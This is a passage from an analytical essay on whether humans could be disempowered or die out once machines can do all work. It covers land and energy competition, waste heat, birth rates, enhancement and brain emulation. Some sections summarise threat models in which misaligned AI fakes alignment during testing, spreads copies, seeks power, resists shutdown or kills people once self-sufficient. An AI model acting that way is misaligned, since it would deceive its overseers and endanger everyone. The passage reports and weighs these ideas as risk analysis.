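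Resistance could begin before the technology arrives. Jedlička thinks that a widespread belief in coming disempowerment could prevent it, because people would act on their fear. This is the opposite of a bank run, in which customers who believe that their bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which public reactions to this fear become strong enough to change the course of AI development.

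People would be divided, however. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", including AI companies, their employees and others whose livelihoods depend on them, opposing people who have lost jobs or independence. People attached to AI companions might join the loyalists, while others might resent machines that watch or direct them. The conflict could end in strict controls on AI, or in a defeat that leaves the losers weaker than before.

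He also objects that countries differ too much for a single account to fit them all. The European Union has strong social protection and stricter AI laws, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has so far relied more on voluntary measures. AI could therefore spread at different speeds and have different effects in each.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance only briefly. Their main answer is that AI would help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that governments would no longer need the police and soldiers who might once have joined a revolt. They could also point out that many of the successes of past labour movements came when employers still depended on workers. Film studios, for example, had to take striking screenwriters seriously because they still needed people to write scripts. An employer would lose no work if people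 whom machines had already replaced went on strike.

They answer the objection that countries differ by pointing to competition. A country that kept people in charge might grow more slowly and lose influence to one that didn't. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 20 per cent a year and the other at 5 per cent, the first will be about 14 times the size of the second after 20 years. The larger country could then put great pressure on the smaller one, but it might have no reason to, and countries with nuclear weapons would be hard to coerce.

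Jedlička's objection is much stronger for the period when people still have jobs, votes and soldiers on their side than for the period after. It shows that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues agree, since they think it's still possible to intervene. But Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress unrest and delay change for decades, and that people could gradually lose influence for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted the process. Whether people keep their influence may therefore depend on whether they organise while employers and governments still need them, and in a prosperous economy they might not see a reason to until it was too late.

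## How could people who are not needed die out?

People who had lost their wages and influence could live on for a very long time, as horses did after losing nearly all their work. Extinction would require something that killed people, deprived them of what they need to live, or kept births below deaths, and it would have to affect every community. Machines might outbid people for land and energy. Competition might favour AI systems that leave nothing for people. Misaligned AI might kill people, deliberately or through carelessness. People might also have too few children. Extinction through low birth rates would take about a thousand years, while some versions of the other routes could take only decades.

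### Outbidding people for land and energy

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until there is barely enough food to keep each person alive. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) suggests that advanced AI could bring this condition back if people can't or don't own the AI systems. While the gap in intelligence between people and machines is small, people could keep control by threatening to switch off the computers. If the gap became very large, people could no more enforce their property rights than a two-year-old could against adults, and machines would earn money and spend it on themselves.

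Machines and people would then compete both at producing goods and at turning goods into more of their own kind. Machines would keep getting better at production and cheaper to reproduce, since the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. At that rate, a dollar buys about 1,000 times as much after 20 years. Raising a child still takes food, housing and many years of care. A machine could therefore pay far more than a person for the same acre or unit of electricity and still profit.

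At first, people would gain from trading with machines, which would mostly need things people don't need much of, such as silicon. But as machines multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy, much as in Barnett's argument about wages. People would have to consume less, and eventually the human population would fall.

People who are not needed could die out without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz think it would be enough if more and more couples decided they couldn't afford the space and education for two children. They give no dates, and the decline could take centuries if smaller families were the only cause.

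The obvious objection is that people already own the land. If rents rise 500-fold, a farmer who owns her fields can still eat what she grows, and she becomes very rich if she rents some of them out. Korinek and Stiglitz accept this and propose a kind of human "reservation", in which the law would forbid people to sell their land to machines and would give people permanent rights to a flow of energy. Without the ban, people would be tempted to sell, because they may be less patient than machines and machines could outbid any human buyer. A government could also tax land and pay the proceeds to everyone. Such a tax does little economic harm, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land.

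High prices alone probably wouldn't cause extinction. People would die out only if they also lost their property, or sold it and spent the money, and nobody was willing to support them. Korinek and Stiglitz note that their remedy assumes that superintelligent machines respect property rights. If they don't, machines could take resources without having to outbid people for them.

### How quickly could machines overheat the planet?

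Machines could also harm people who own plenty of land, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put current human energy use at roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. About 30 per cent of that sunlight is reflected back into space and the planet absorbs the rest, so energy use could grow about 7,000-fold before it matched what Earth absorbs. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, this would take

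ln(7,000) / ln(1.3) ≈ 34 years

Korinek and Stiglitz give a starting figure of about 0.1 per cent, which would shorten the time to 25 years. The lower figure of about 0.01 per cent seems right, since people use about 20 terawatts and sunlight delivers about 170,000.

Growth of 30 per cent a year is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. At 2 per cent, the same increase would take about 450 years. But 30 per cent is close to the rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of an economy that needs no human workers. In that example, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of factories are doing so at any time, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

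If the machines ran on nuclear fusion, or on sunlight collected in space and beamed down, all the energy they used would add extra heat to Earth. Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. The following figures are rough estimates based on the physics of radiation.

| Machine heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 30% growth | Years if energy use doubles annually | Approximate warming |
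|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 6 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 25 | 9 | 7°C |
| 100% | 34 | 13 | 50°C or more |

These figures leave out effects such as extra water vapour in the air, which would probably make the warming worse. A rise of 50°C would end farming and make it impossible to live outdoors almost anywhere. The rise of 7°C nine years earlier might not kill everyone but would be a catastrophe. For the first 16 years, there would be little warming to alarm anybody.

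Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the surface anyway, but they would take up space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that panels on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times today's energy use, a level that would be reached after about 18 years of growth at 30 per cent a year. If growth continued much beyond that, the panels would have to cover farmland and forests.

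It seems unlikely that machines would keep heating Earth until it was 50°C warmer. Heat is bad for electronics, and solar farms in space could supply over a billion times as much energy as people use now. Machines might also learn to do more with less energy. But a data centre can operate in a climate where crops fail, so the temperature at which machines stopped might already be too hot for people.

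### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition could favour AI systems that give people nothing, even if most early ones were friendly. In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines digital minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their income on things people value, such as art, play and friendship, while others spend everything on growth. If nobody restrains them, the second kind eventually owns almost everything. Bostrom thinks only a single authority able to set rules for the whole world could reliably prevent this. By the same reasoning, AI systems that spend money on keeping people alive would lose out to those that don't.

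Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to AI more directly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and the differences affect how many offspring individuals have. AI systems arguably meet all three conditions, because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones, and make more copies of those that do well. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to favour systems that outcompete others, and fears that deception and power-seeking would often help systems do so. A system that made itself hard to switch off would also tend to last longer.

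But AI systems don't breed on their own. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that their development is more like the domestication of animals, because people choose which systems to copy. Dog breeders selected for obedience, and buyers of AI could do the same. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Complete substitution would make that possible, since machines could then build and run other machines without human help.

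AI systems also might not compete with one another. Exact copies of one model could share aims and cooperate, as the cells of a body do. An AI system that cared about people could check its copies for errors and so preserve that trait for a very long time, which animals can't do with their offspring.

Selection might also be slow. Suppose systems that spend nothing on people start with 1 per cent of all resources and grow by 30 per cent a year. If the other systems give up a tenth of their growth to support people, they grow by 27 per cent a year, and the systems that spend nothing on people hold half of all resources after about 200 years. If supporting people takes only a hundredth of their growth, this takes about 2,000 years. Even this calculation overstates the pressure, because the cost of feeding a fixed number of people becomes a smaller share of a growing economy. Growth would also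 hit physical limits long before then.

Selection would work much faster if machines had to give up growth to protect people, for example to keep the planet cool. A group of machines that accepted such a limit could soon be much smaller than one that didn't. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about automated industry, similarly argues that competition makes it hard to keep growth low. So selection seems a weak reason to expect machines to stop feeding people, but a fairly strong reason to think they might ruin the environment people live in.

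### Killing by misaligned AI

The best-known scenario is that AI kills everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad ways AI could lead to catastrophe. People could use it as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. The article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's view that today's systems can't cause a loss of control.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the usual argument that a highly capable, misaligned future system, whatever its aims, could probably achieve them more easily if it had more resources and no one could switch it off. It might therefore behave well during testing and wait until it had copied itself widely before acting on its aims. They point to early experiments in which language models pretended, in a sense, to share their trainers' aims, and say that no solution to this problem has won wide agreement.

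An AI system might kill people without hating them, either because they were in its way or to take the land and energy they were using.

Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, replacement chips, cooling and repairs. If everybody died, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the AI. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to RAND, an American research organisation, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. Killing everyone now would therefore prevent an AI system from achieving anything lasting.

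According to Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), this protection ends when AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that it and its machinery could keep running and multiplying even if every human died. Robots would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations, and repair one another. Cotra thinks this is plausibly 5 to 10 years away. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* grew out of a public disagreement about that timing, and the evidence on robots is still too limited to settle it.

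Machines could become self-sufficient before they replace humans in every job. They would have to do all the work that keeps them running, but they wouldn't need to cut hair, comfort the dying or play chess for an audience. They also wouldn't need to be cheaper than human workers, only able to do the necessary work without them. People could still have well-paid jobs even after machines could keep running without human help.

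Machines' dependence on people also protects people less than it seems to. Machines that needed a few million technicians could keep those people alive, perhaps by force, and let everyone else die. An AI system might also misjudge what it needs. And dependence would not protect anyone from a person who uses AI to kill and doesn't care what happens to the machines afterwards.

A small self-sufficient machine economy would still be vulnerable, so its speed of growth matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect automation to start an "industrial explosion", in which factories and robots build more factories and robots. They think output could double every few years, or even every few months, once machines no longer need human operators.

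They illustrate the incentive with a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker on $50,000 a year. Because it can work about five times as many hours, it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. But this calculation uses the present price of the work, which would fall as robots became common.

Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, estimate that automated factories using present physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from official American tables of what each industry buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy coal, electricity and machinery, and machinery makers buy steel. The article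 uses these tables to estimate how long all the industries together would take to duplicate themselves if machines supplied the labour.

If robots began by producing a thousandth of the world's industrial output and doubled their production every year, they would match today's total in 10 years. Real growth would probably be slower at first, because people would have to build the early robots, approve the mines and connect the power lines. Even if growth were several times slower, it would be fast compared with the time governments usually need to reach agreement.

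In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

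Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI fired all 12,000-plus of the world's warheads, because there aren't enough to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland. Disease is a more plausible threat, but even one that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to repopulate the world. AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but the team found that deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

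The conclusion was that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

This is good evidence that a single disaster would probably leave survivors, but weaker evidence that people would survive machines that no longer need them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that once people have permanently lost control, AI has no need to hurry and could kill the survivors years or centuries later. Vermeer's team would probably agree that this is possible, since they list the ability to keep operating without people as one of the four requirements.

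The first requirement is more doubtful. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team was studying deliberate attacks. An industrial economy that overheated the planet could kill people without anyone intending it, just as people have wiped out many species without trying to. Survivors in remote places would be safe from most weapons but not from a change in the global climate.

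Machines that can keep running without people have no reason to kill them unless the machines have the wrong aims. If engineers can make AI systems reliably do what people want, self-sufficient machines are very useful. Their owners might still use them against other people, but the owners would survive. This route to extinction therefore depends much more on whether engineers can prevent misalignment than on whether people still have jobs.

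### Too few births

Humanity could also die out without anyone killing anyone. If women have one child each on average, each generation is half the size of the one before. At that rate, a population of 8 billion would shrink to nobody after 33 generations, or about 1,000 years at 30 years per generation. It would fall to about 4,000 after 21 generations, or 630 years, and RAND estimates that even 4,000 people might be enough for a recovery.

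One child per woman is no longer an extreme assumption. South Korea's fertility rate has been below that since 2018, although the world average is still a little above two. It is unclear whether complete substitution would push more countries to that level and keep them there.

People who are not needed could die out by having too few children, for several reasons. Korinek and Stiglitz expect high prices for land and energy to discourage people from having children. Some people might decide not to have children who would have no useful role as adults. Governments now encourage births partly because they need future workers and taxpayers to support the old, and they would lose that reason if machines did the work. People might also find AI companions easier to live with than each other.

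There seems to be no good evidence yet that AI companions reduce births. Birth rates in rich countries fell for decades before these products existed, and South Korea's fell below one child per woman four years before ChatGPT appeared. Korinek and Stiglitz cite a 2017 study by Mark Aguiar and colleagues, which found that young American men with little education were spending more of their time on computers and less on paid work. The study suggests that entertainment can compete for time with other parts of life, but it measured working hours rather than births.

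Any effect of AI companions on births would be hard to measure. Lonely people are probably more likely to use a companion, so researchers could easily find that users have fewer children even if the companions aren't the cause. They would need to follow similar users and non-users for years, since most births come long after a couple meet. AI companions might reduce births somewhat, but at present that is a guess.

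The main weakness of the low-birth route is that some communities have more children than others. Suppose 8 million people, a thousandth of the world's population, belong to communities where women have three children each, while everybody else has one. After ten generations, or about 300 years, those communities would have grown to about 460 million and everyone else would have shrunk to about 8 million. The world's population would be much smaller than today's but growing again. This assumes that people have as many children as their parents did, and many people from large families have fewer. But extinction by this route requires births to stay too low in every community for centuries, including those that value large families most.

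A rich machine economy could also make children much easier to raise. Parents with no jobs would have more time, and machines could clean, cook and help at night. A society that still controlled its resources would have centuries to notice its population falling and respond. Low birth rates therefore seem more likely to shrink humanity than to end it, unless people have also lost the land and income they would need to recover.

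### Would it be cheap to keep people alive?

An economy rich enough to make people unnecessary could easily afford to keep them. In the earlier illustration, about 1 per cent of output was enough to give everybody $20,000 a year. All the energy people use today is about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth, and that sunlight is less than a billionth of what the Sun gives off. Machines that had spread through the solar system would therefore lose very little by leaving Earth alone.

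In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's output to the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. A gift's small size makes it more likely only if the giver has some wish to give, and the same would apply to a superintelligence sparing Earth's sunlight.

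That seems right about machines that care nothing for people, but the wish needed to keep people alive could be very weak. Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a stranger's life in front of him, and people spend money on saving pandas that do nothing for them in return. If AI systems learned even a little concern for people from their makers, it might be enough when the cost was so small. People might also have a claim that some machines or their owners chose to respect. But people have let many species die out that they could have saved for very little, usually because nobody who could save them was paying attention.

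Supporting people would also require machines to give up much more while they were still growing on Earth. People need a habitable climate as well as food, and preserving one could mean stopping growth after 16 years at 30 per cent. Machines could move their industry into space, but that might take time, and any that waited could fall behind the rest.

Whether people survive also depends on how many machines or owners must agree to protect them. One generous owner could feed all of humanity even if every other owner refused to contribute, but could not keep the planet cool if the others went on heating it. The low cost of keeping people alive is therefore a good reply to the fear that they would starve in a rich economy, provided somebody in power cares about them at all. It is a weaker reply to the fear that they would lose a habitable planet, because nearly everyone with enough machines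 to ruin it would have to hold back, or somebody would have to be strong enough to make them.

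## Could people improve themselves instead of being replaced?

People might try to keep up with machines by working alongside them, connecting to them, or changing their own bodies and brains. Any of these could make people healthier and more capable. But an improved person keeps an economic role only while the human part adds something machines can't supply more cheaply. Under complete substitution, machines can supply everything the human part adds more cheaply. Self-improvement therefore seems more likely to delay replacement, or to help people live well after it, than to prevent it.

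### Butler's two answers

Butler takes both sides of the question in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his early journalism. "Darwin among the Machines", a June 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, treats machines as a new kingdom of life. It argues that people act as natural selection by keeping the designs that serve them best, and that machines improve so much faster than animals that people are creating their own successors. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to us. Machines would treat people kindly, because they would still need people to feed, repair and build them.

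Butler saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which is roughly what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI. He ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

In "Lucubratio Ebria", published in July 1865, Samuel Butler called the earlier view that machines would triumph over humanity a mistake. He described machines as extra limbs. A pocket-book holds part of a man's memory, and a railway train is a giant foot that five hundred people can share. He argued that machines can't defeat humanity because they are part of it, and that every invention makes people more capable.

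Butler also noticed that these mechanical limbs cost money. A rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself whenever he wants to travel, but a poor man can't. Butler concluded, again half joking, that the main varieties of humanity were now the rich and the poor. If he was right, people who lost their wages could no longer afford most of these limbs.

A limb does nothing until its owner moves it. The same was true of the steam engine, which needed a driver, and is still true of most software, but it is much less true of a machine that can decide what to do and then do it. The 1865 article therefore describes the machines of the next century and a half better than the letter does, but the letter may be the better guide to complete substitution. Butler later became less hopeful. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, his 1872 novel *Erewhon* compares machines to parasites that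 live off people's preference for material comfort.

### Bernal and Campbell

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British scientist J. D. Bernal took the idea of extra limbs much further. He argued that breeding better humans would be slow and that flesh and blood would eventually limit the results, so he proposed replacing the body. After 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, a person would have surgeons move their brain into a rigid cylinder, with an artificial blood supply and nerves connected to instruments and mechanical limbs.

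Bernal considered the objection that people could get the same powers from machines outside the body. He replied that human physiology would eventually become the limit, and that even a clumsy early mechanical body would be better than death. Brains could then be wired together, so that memories outlived the people who formed them, and synthetic parts could gradually replace the brain cells. He thought the inheritance of the original human line would effectively disappear in the end. Self-improvement on this scale would also replace people, though gradually and presumably with their consent.

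Bernal admitted that changing the body would change the mind in ways nobody could predict, and that this might wreck the whole organism. People would also want different things after each change, so they couldn't judge the final result by what they wanted at the start.

Bernal imagined that only scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, would transform themselves, while psychological techniques kept everyone else contented and docile. He thought this, or something like it, had about an even chance of happening. The transformed minority might reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence, or move into space and leave Earth as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants didn't know they were in one.

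Bernal also gave reasons why humanity might not split. Scientists feel loyal to other people, and they need technicians and a large population from which to recruit talent. He expected these ties to weaken with time. Complete substitution would remove the need for technicians and recruits at once, because machines could do both the technicians' work and the research.

*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a science fiction story, presents human-machine partnership more favorably. Machines reason flawlessly but slowly, people leap to conclusions without knowing how, and together they advance science. Yet only a handful of people contribute anything to the partnership. Most are "quite useless", and their number falls from nearly ten billion in 2100 to two million in 2500, halving about every 33 years, which is close to what one child per woman would produce. Invaders from another star then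 kill everybody except two scientists, and the machines eventually carry on alone.

### What alarmed Bill Joy

By the 1990s some engineers hoped people could avoid being replaced by machines by becoming machines themselves. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who welcomed the prospect of machine descendants, thought a person's mind could be moved into a robot. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to gradually merge with their technology and become almost immortal.

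Kurzweil gave an early copy of his book to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that a passage in the book troubled him before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

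The passage describes a hypothetical future in which machines can do everything better than people. People might then hand decisions to machines without any revolt or deliberate surrender. Machine decisions would bring better results, so people would delegate more and more of them, until society became too complex for people to run. By then, people could not switch the machines off because they would depend on them to stay alive.

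Alternatively, a small elite might keep control. It would no longer need other people's work, and better technology would make the population easier to control. A ruthless elite could kill everyone else. A milder one could use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out, and a kind one could feed them, give them hobbies and treat anyone who was unhappy. According to the passage, people in that last case would be no freer than domestic animals.

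The account of drifting into dependence still seems strong, and Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar argument in much more detail. The account of the elite is weaker because it depends on the elite staying united and keeping control of its own machines. Its description of everyone else as a burden is also doubtful, since supporting them might take only about 1 per cent of output. But their survival would indeed depend on the elite's goodwill.

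Joy didn't think merging with machines would solve the problem. He doubted that a person downloaded into a robot would still be the same person, or even human. When he raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may well be true, but people can also get used to losses. Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he expected merging to work less well than its supporters imagined.

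### Working with AI

Chess offers the longest record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Their skill lay in knowing which program to trust in which position. People probably kept some of this advantage for ten or fifteen years, though nobody can date its end exactly. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly every game now ends in a draw, and a person with a good program can rarely beat another good program.

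Research on other tasks has found a similar pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did relatively well at creating content such as text, and badly at making decisions.

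A person can make a better machine's results worse. Suppose an AI system would diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly, but a doctor decides ten of the cases herself. She gets five of them right, where the AI would have got eight, so together they get 87 right. The doctor helps only if she can tell when the machine is wrong, which becomes harder as its mistakes become rarer and less obvious.

In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 92 per cent. The doctors had not been trained to use it, so training might have closed some of the gap. But training can only bring a team up to the machine's level unless the doctor adds knowledge or observations that the machine lacks.

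People still add a lot in work where the aim is unclear, as in much of the research that AI systems now help with. That could last for years, but it would end under complete substitution, because machines would also choose the aims and check the results better and more cheaply. Competition would then favour firms that removed the person from the team, except where laws or customers insisted on a human.

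### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands or sends signals back to the brain. Its main users so far are people with paralysis. In one 2024 study, a man who had almost lost his speech to a nerve disease used an implant to communicate through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with about 97 per cent of the words correct. This was a great improvement for him, but ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

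Engineers also measure these devices in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. The company Neuralink says the first person to receive its implant reached about 8 bits per second when moving a cursor in 2024. This is close to what a healthy person manages with a mouse, so the implant restored an ability most people already have.

Faster implants might help less than expected, because the limit may lie in the brain itself. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people process only about 10 bits per second when they type, speak or play games, although their senses take in about a billion. A book of 100,000 words contains very roughly 600,000 bits, so it would take nearly 17 hours to absorb at that rate. A fast internet connection could transmit it in less than a thousandth of a second.

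Bernal would propose extending the brain itself, and an interface that did part of a person's thinking might do that. But the person would then be the slow part of a fast system. A company would have no reason to include her brain if the added machinery could do the work without it. She might still want the implant for her own purposes, such as understanding what machines were doing or enjoying music more.

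### Genes and drugs

Genetic enhancement is slower still. Parents who use IVF can already test embryos and choose one whose genes predict a higher IQ. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Companies that sell such tests now claim larger gains, and better knowledge of the genes involved would increase them.

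Even a much larger effect would come late. A child born in 2027 will be ready for skilled work in about 2047, while the length of task that leading AI models can complete has recently been doubling every few months. Even if progress slowed a great deal, AI could still be far ahead by then. Parents also can't update a child's genes each time a better version appears, the way a company can replace its software overnight. Editing genes in adults might eventually avoid the wait, although much of the brain's structure forms in childhood.

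Drugs work within hours but have smaller effects. In a 2017 trial, 39 chess players took the stimulants modafinil and methylphenidate, spent longer thinking about their moves, and lost more games by running out of time. With those games excluded, the drugs improved the players' results somewhat, but far less than a free chess program on a phone would have.

Health is a better reason to pursue biological enhancement than competition with AI. A treatment that prevented dementia would be worth having even if nobody needed a job. People who lived longer and thought more clearly might also govern themselves better, which could matter a lot while they still had influence over machines. If only rich people could afford such treatments, the gap between rich and poor could widen, and even the rich would be unlikely to keep up with AI.

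### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the limits of biology. Researchers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to build a working copy on a computer. The copy could in principle run faster than a brain, make backups and duplicate itself.

This is still a long way off. In 1986 scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm's nervous system, but nobody has yet reproduced all of the worm's behaviour from the map. In 2024 a team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A simplified computer model based on the map correctly predicted which neurons take part when a fly tastes sugar or cleans its antennae. In 2025 another team mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain.

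None of these results is a copy of a particular animal with its memories. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a neuron does, such as how its connections strengthen with experience. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's. To make the most detailed maps, researchers currently have to slice the brain very thinly, so the original doesn't survive. AI may well reach complete substitution first and then help to develop emulation.

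An emulated person might not be able to earn a living. Suppose running her takes 10^17 operations per second, while an AI system built for her job does the same work with 10^15. Her work is then worth only a hundredth of what it costs to run her. Even if no special-purpose system were better, an employer could run another copy of her or of somebody else, so competition would push her pay down towards her running costs. She would need property or support, as a biological person would.

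Competition would also reward changes to an emulated person's mind. An employer might prefer a version of her that never got bored, missed her family or wanted a day off. It might also prefer one that used less computing power because someone had removed the parts of her mind the job didn't need. This is again the problem of selection among competing minds. Laws could protect emulated people from such editing, but only if someone with power wanted to enforce them.

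### Would the copy be the same person?

Emulation might still be worth having as a way to survive, but whether it would work depends on what makes somebody the same person over time. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes Moravec's view that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the machinery underneath doesn't matter: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved." He reasons that the body replaces much of its material during a lifetime, and that nobody thinks this kills us.

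The New Atlantis replies that our identity is bound up with our bodies. A robotic version of a person would think much faster, never forget and have different senses, so it would soon have little in common with the original. It might be connected to her only as weakly as an adult is to the baby she once was. This is a good reason to expect emulated people to become strange, but the comparison seems to support Moravec, because most of us believe the baby survived and grew up even though almost everything about her changed.

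Duplication is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a scanner copies Maria's brain without harming her, and the copy wakes up in a computer. The copy remembers Maria's childhood and believes it is Maria. But Maria is still sitting in the scanner, with no reason to think she has moved into the computer. If the technicians now kill her, it is hard to see how her death could turn the copy into her. A scan that destroys the brain has the same result, except that Maria and the copy never exist at the same time.

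Bernal's gradual method avoids having two Marias at once. If surgeons replaced her brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts that did the same job, she could stay awake throughout, and there would be no obvious moment at which she died. Bernal claimed that this would preserve the continuity of consciousness. It might, but nobody knows whether synthetic parts can support consciousness at all. If they can't, her consciousness might fade while she still behaved normally and said she felt fine.

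The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in survival, and that it should be enough if someone in the future has the right psychological connections to us. On that view, Maria could regard the copy as about as good as surviving, even if it isn't strictly her. Many people find this hard to believe when they imagine themselves in the scanner. It seems reasonable to think a copy might comfort Maria's family and continue her projects, but not to treat it as a safe way for her to avoid death.

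Even if emulation preserved people, biological humans could still go extinct, though some would have successors who remembered being human.

### Has technology improved human life?

All these proposals assume that more technology would be good for people. Verdoux (2009) disputes this in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, arguing that believers in progress count the problems technology solves and overlook the ones it creates. One of his examples is the petrol car, which some people welcomed because it would rid the streets of horse manure, but which brought pollution of its own. Similarly, if engineers one day built tiny machines to defend us against other tiny machines that destroy the environment, the defences would only restore the safety we have now.

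Verdoux also argues that technology has made extinction more likely. He counts one or two kinds of existential risk before 1945 and 23 in Bostrom's later list, most of them created by technology. This count is weak evidence, because anyone can lengthen such a list by splitting its entries, and four of the 23 are catch-all categories for unforeseen risks.

He also cites alarming estimates from several thinkers, but these don't form a clear trend. The philosopher John Leslie's 30 per cent chance of extinction covers five centuries, or about 7 per cent per century if the risk is constant. President Kennedy's estimate of one in three to one in two during the Cuban missile crisis was for nuclear war, which people might have survived. Still, Verdoux's basic point seems right, because people had no obvious means of destroying themselves before nuclear weapons and may now have several.

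His claim about ordinary life is much harder to defend. Average life expectancy worldwide was about 30 years in 1800 and is about 73 today. More than four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, and fewer than one in twenty-five do now. Economic historians estimate that about three-quarters of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, while about a tenth do today. The older poverty figures are rough, but the change is too large for bad records to explain.

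Verdoux could reply that farming and cities created many of the diseases that medicine later cured, and he points to evidence that hunter-gatherers were healthy and had more leisure than most modern people. Farming probably did make many people less healthy for thousands of years, so health hasn't improved steadily. But technology didn't create high child mortality. In studies of recent hunter-gatherers, typically close to half of all children die before adulthood. Vaccines, clean water and better food supplies have made living conditions much better than they were before farming.

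These figures can't show that the risks are small, because they cover only what has happened so far. People can accept that technology has greatly improved their lives and still share Verdoux's fear that it could lead to human extinction.

Verdoux nevertheless supports enhancement. He thinks it is safer than giving up advanced technology or carrying on as now, even though it too makes self-destruction more likely. For this to be true of the dangers from AI, enhanced people would have to arrive in time to deal with them. Embryo selection would not produce skilled adults until the 2040s, brain implants still mostly restore lost abilities, and brain emulation has not advanced beyond the fly.

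## Would it be a loss if machines succeeded humanity?

If enhancement can't keep people ahead of machines, the machines may eventually replace them. Some writers would welcome this if the machines were good enough. Their critics doubt that the machines would be, or think that even excellent machines wouldn't make up for the end of the human species. Whether it would be a loss also depends largely on how humanity ended.

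### Machines as children

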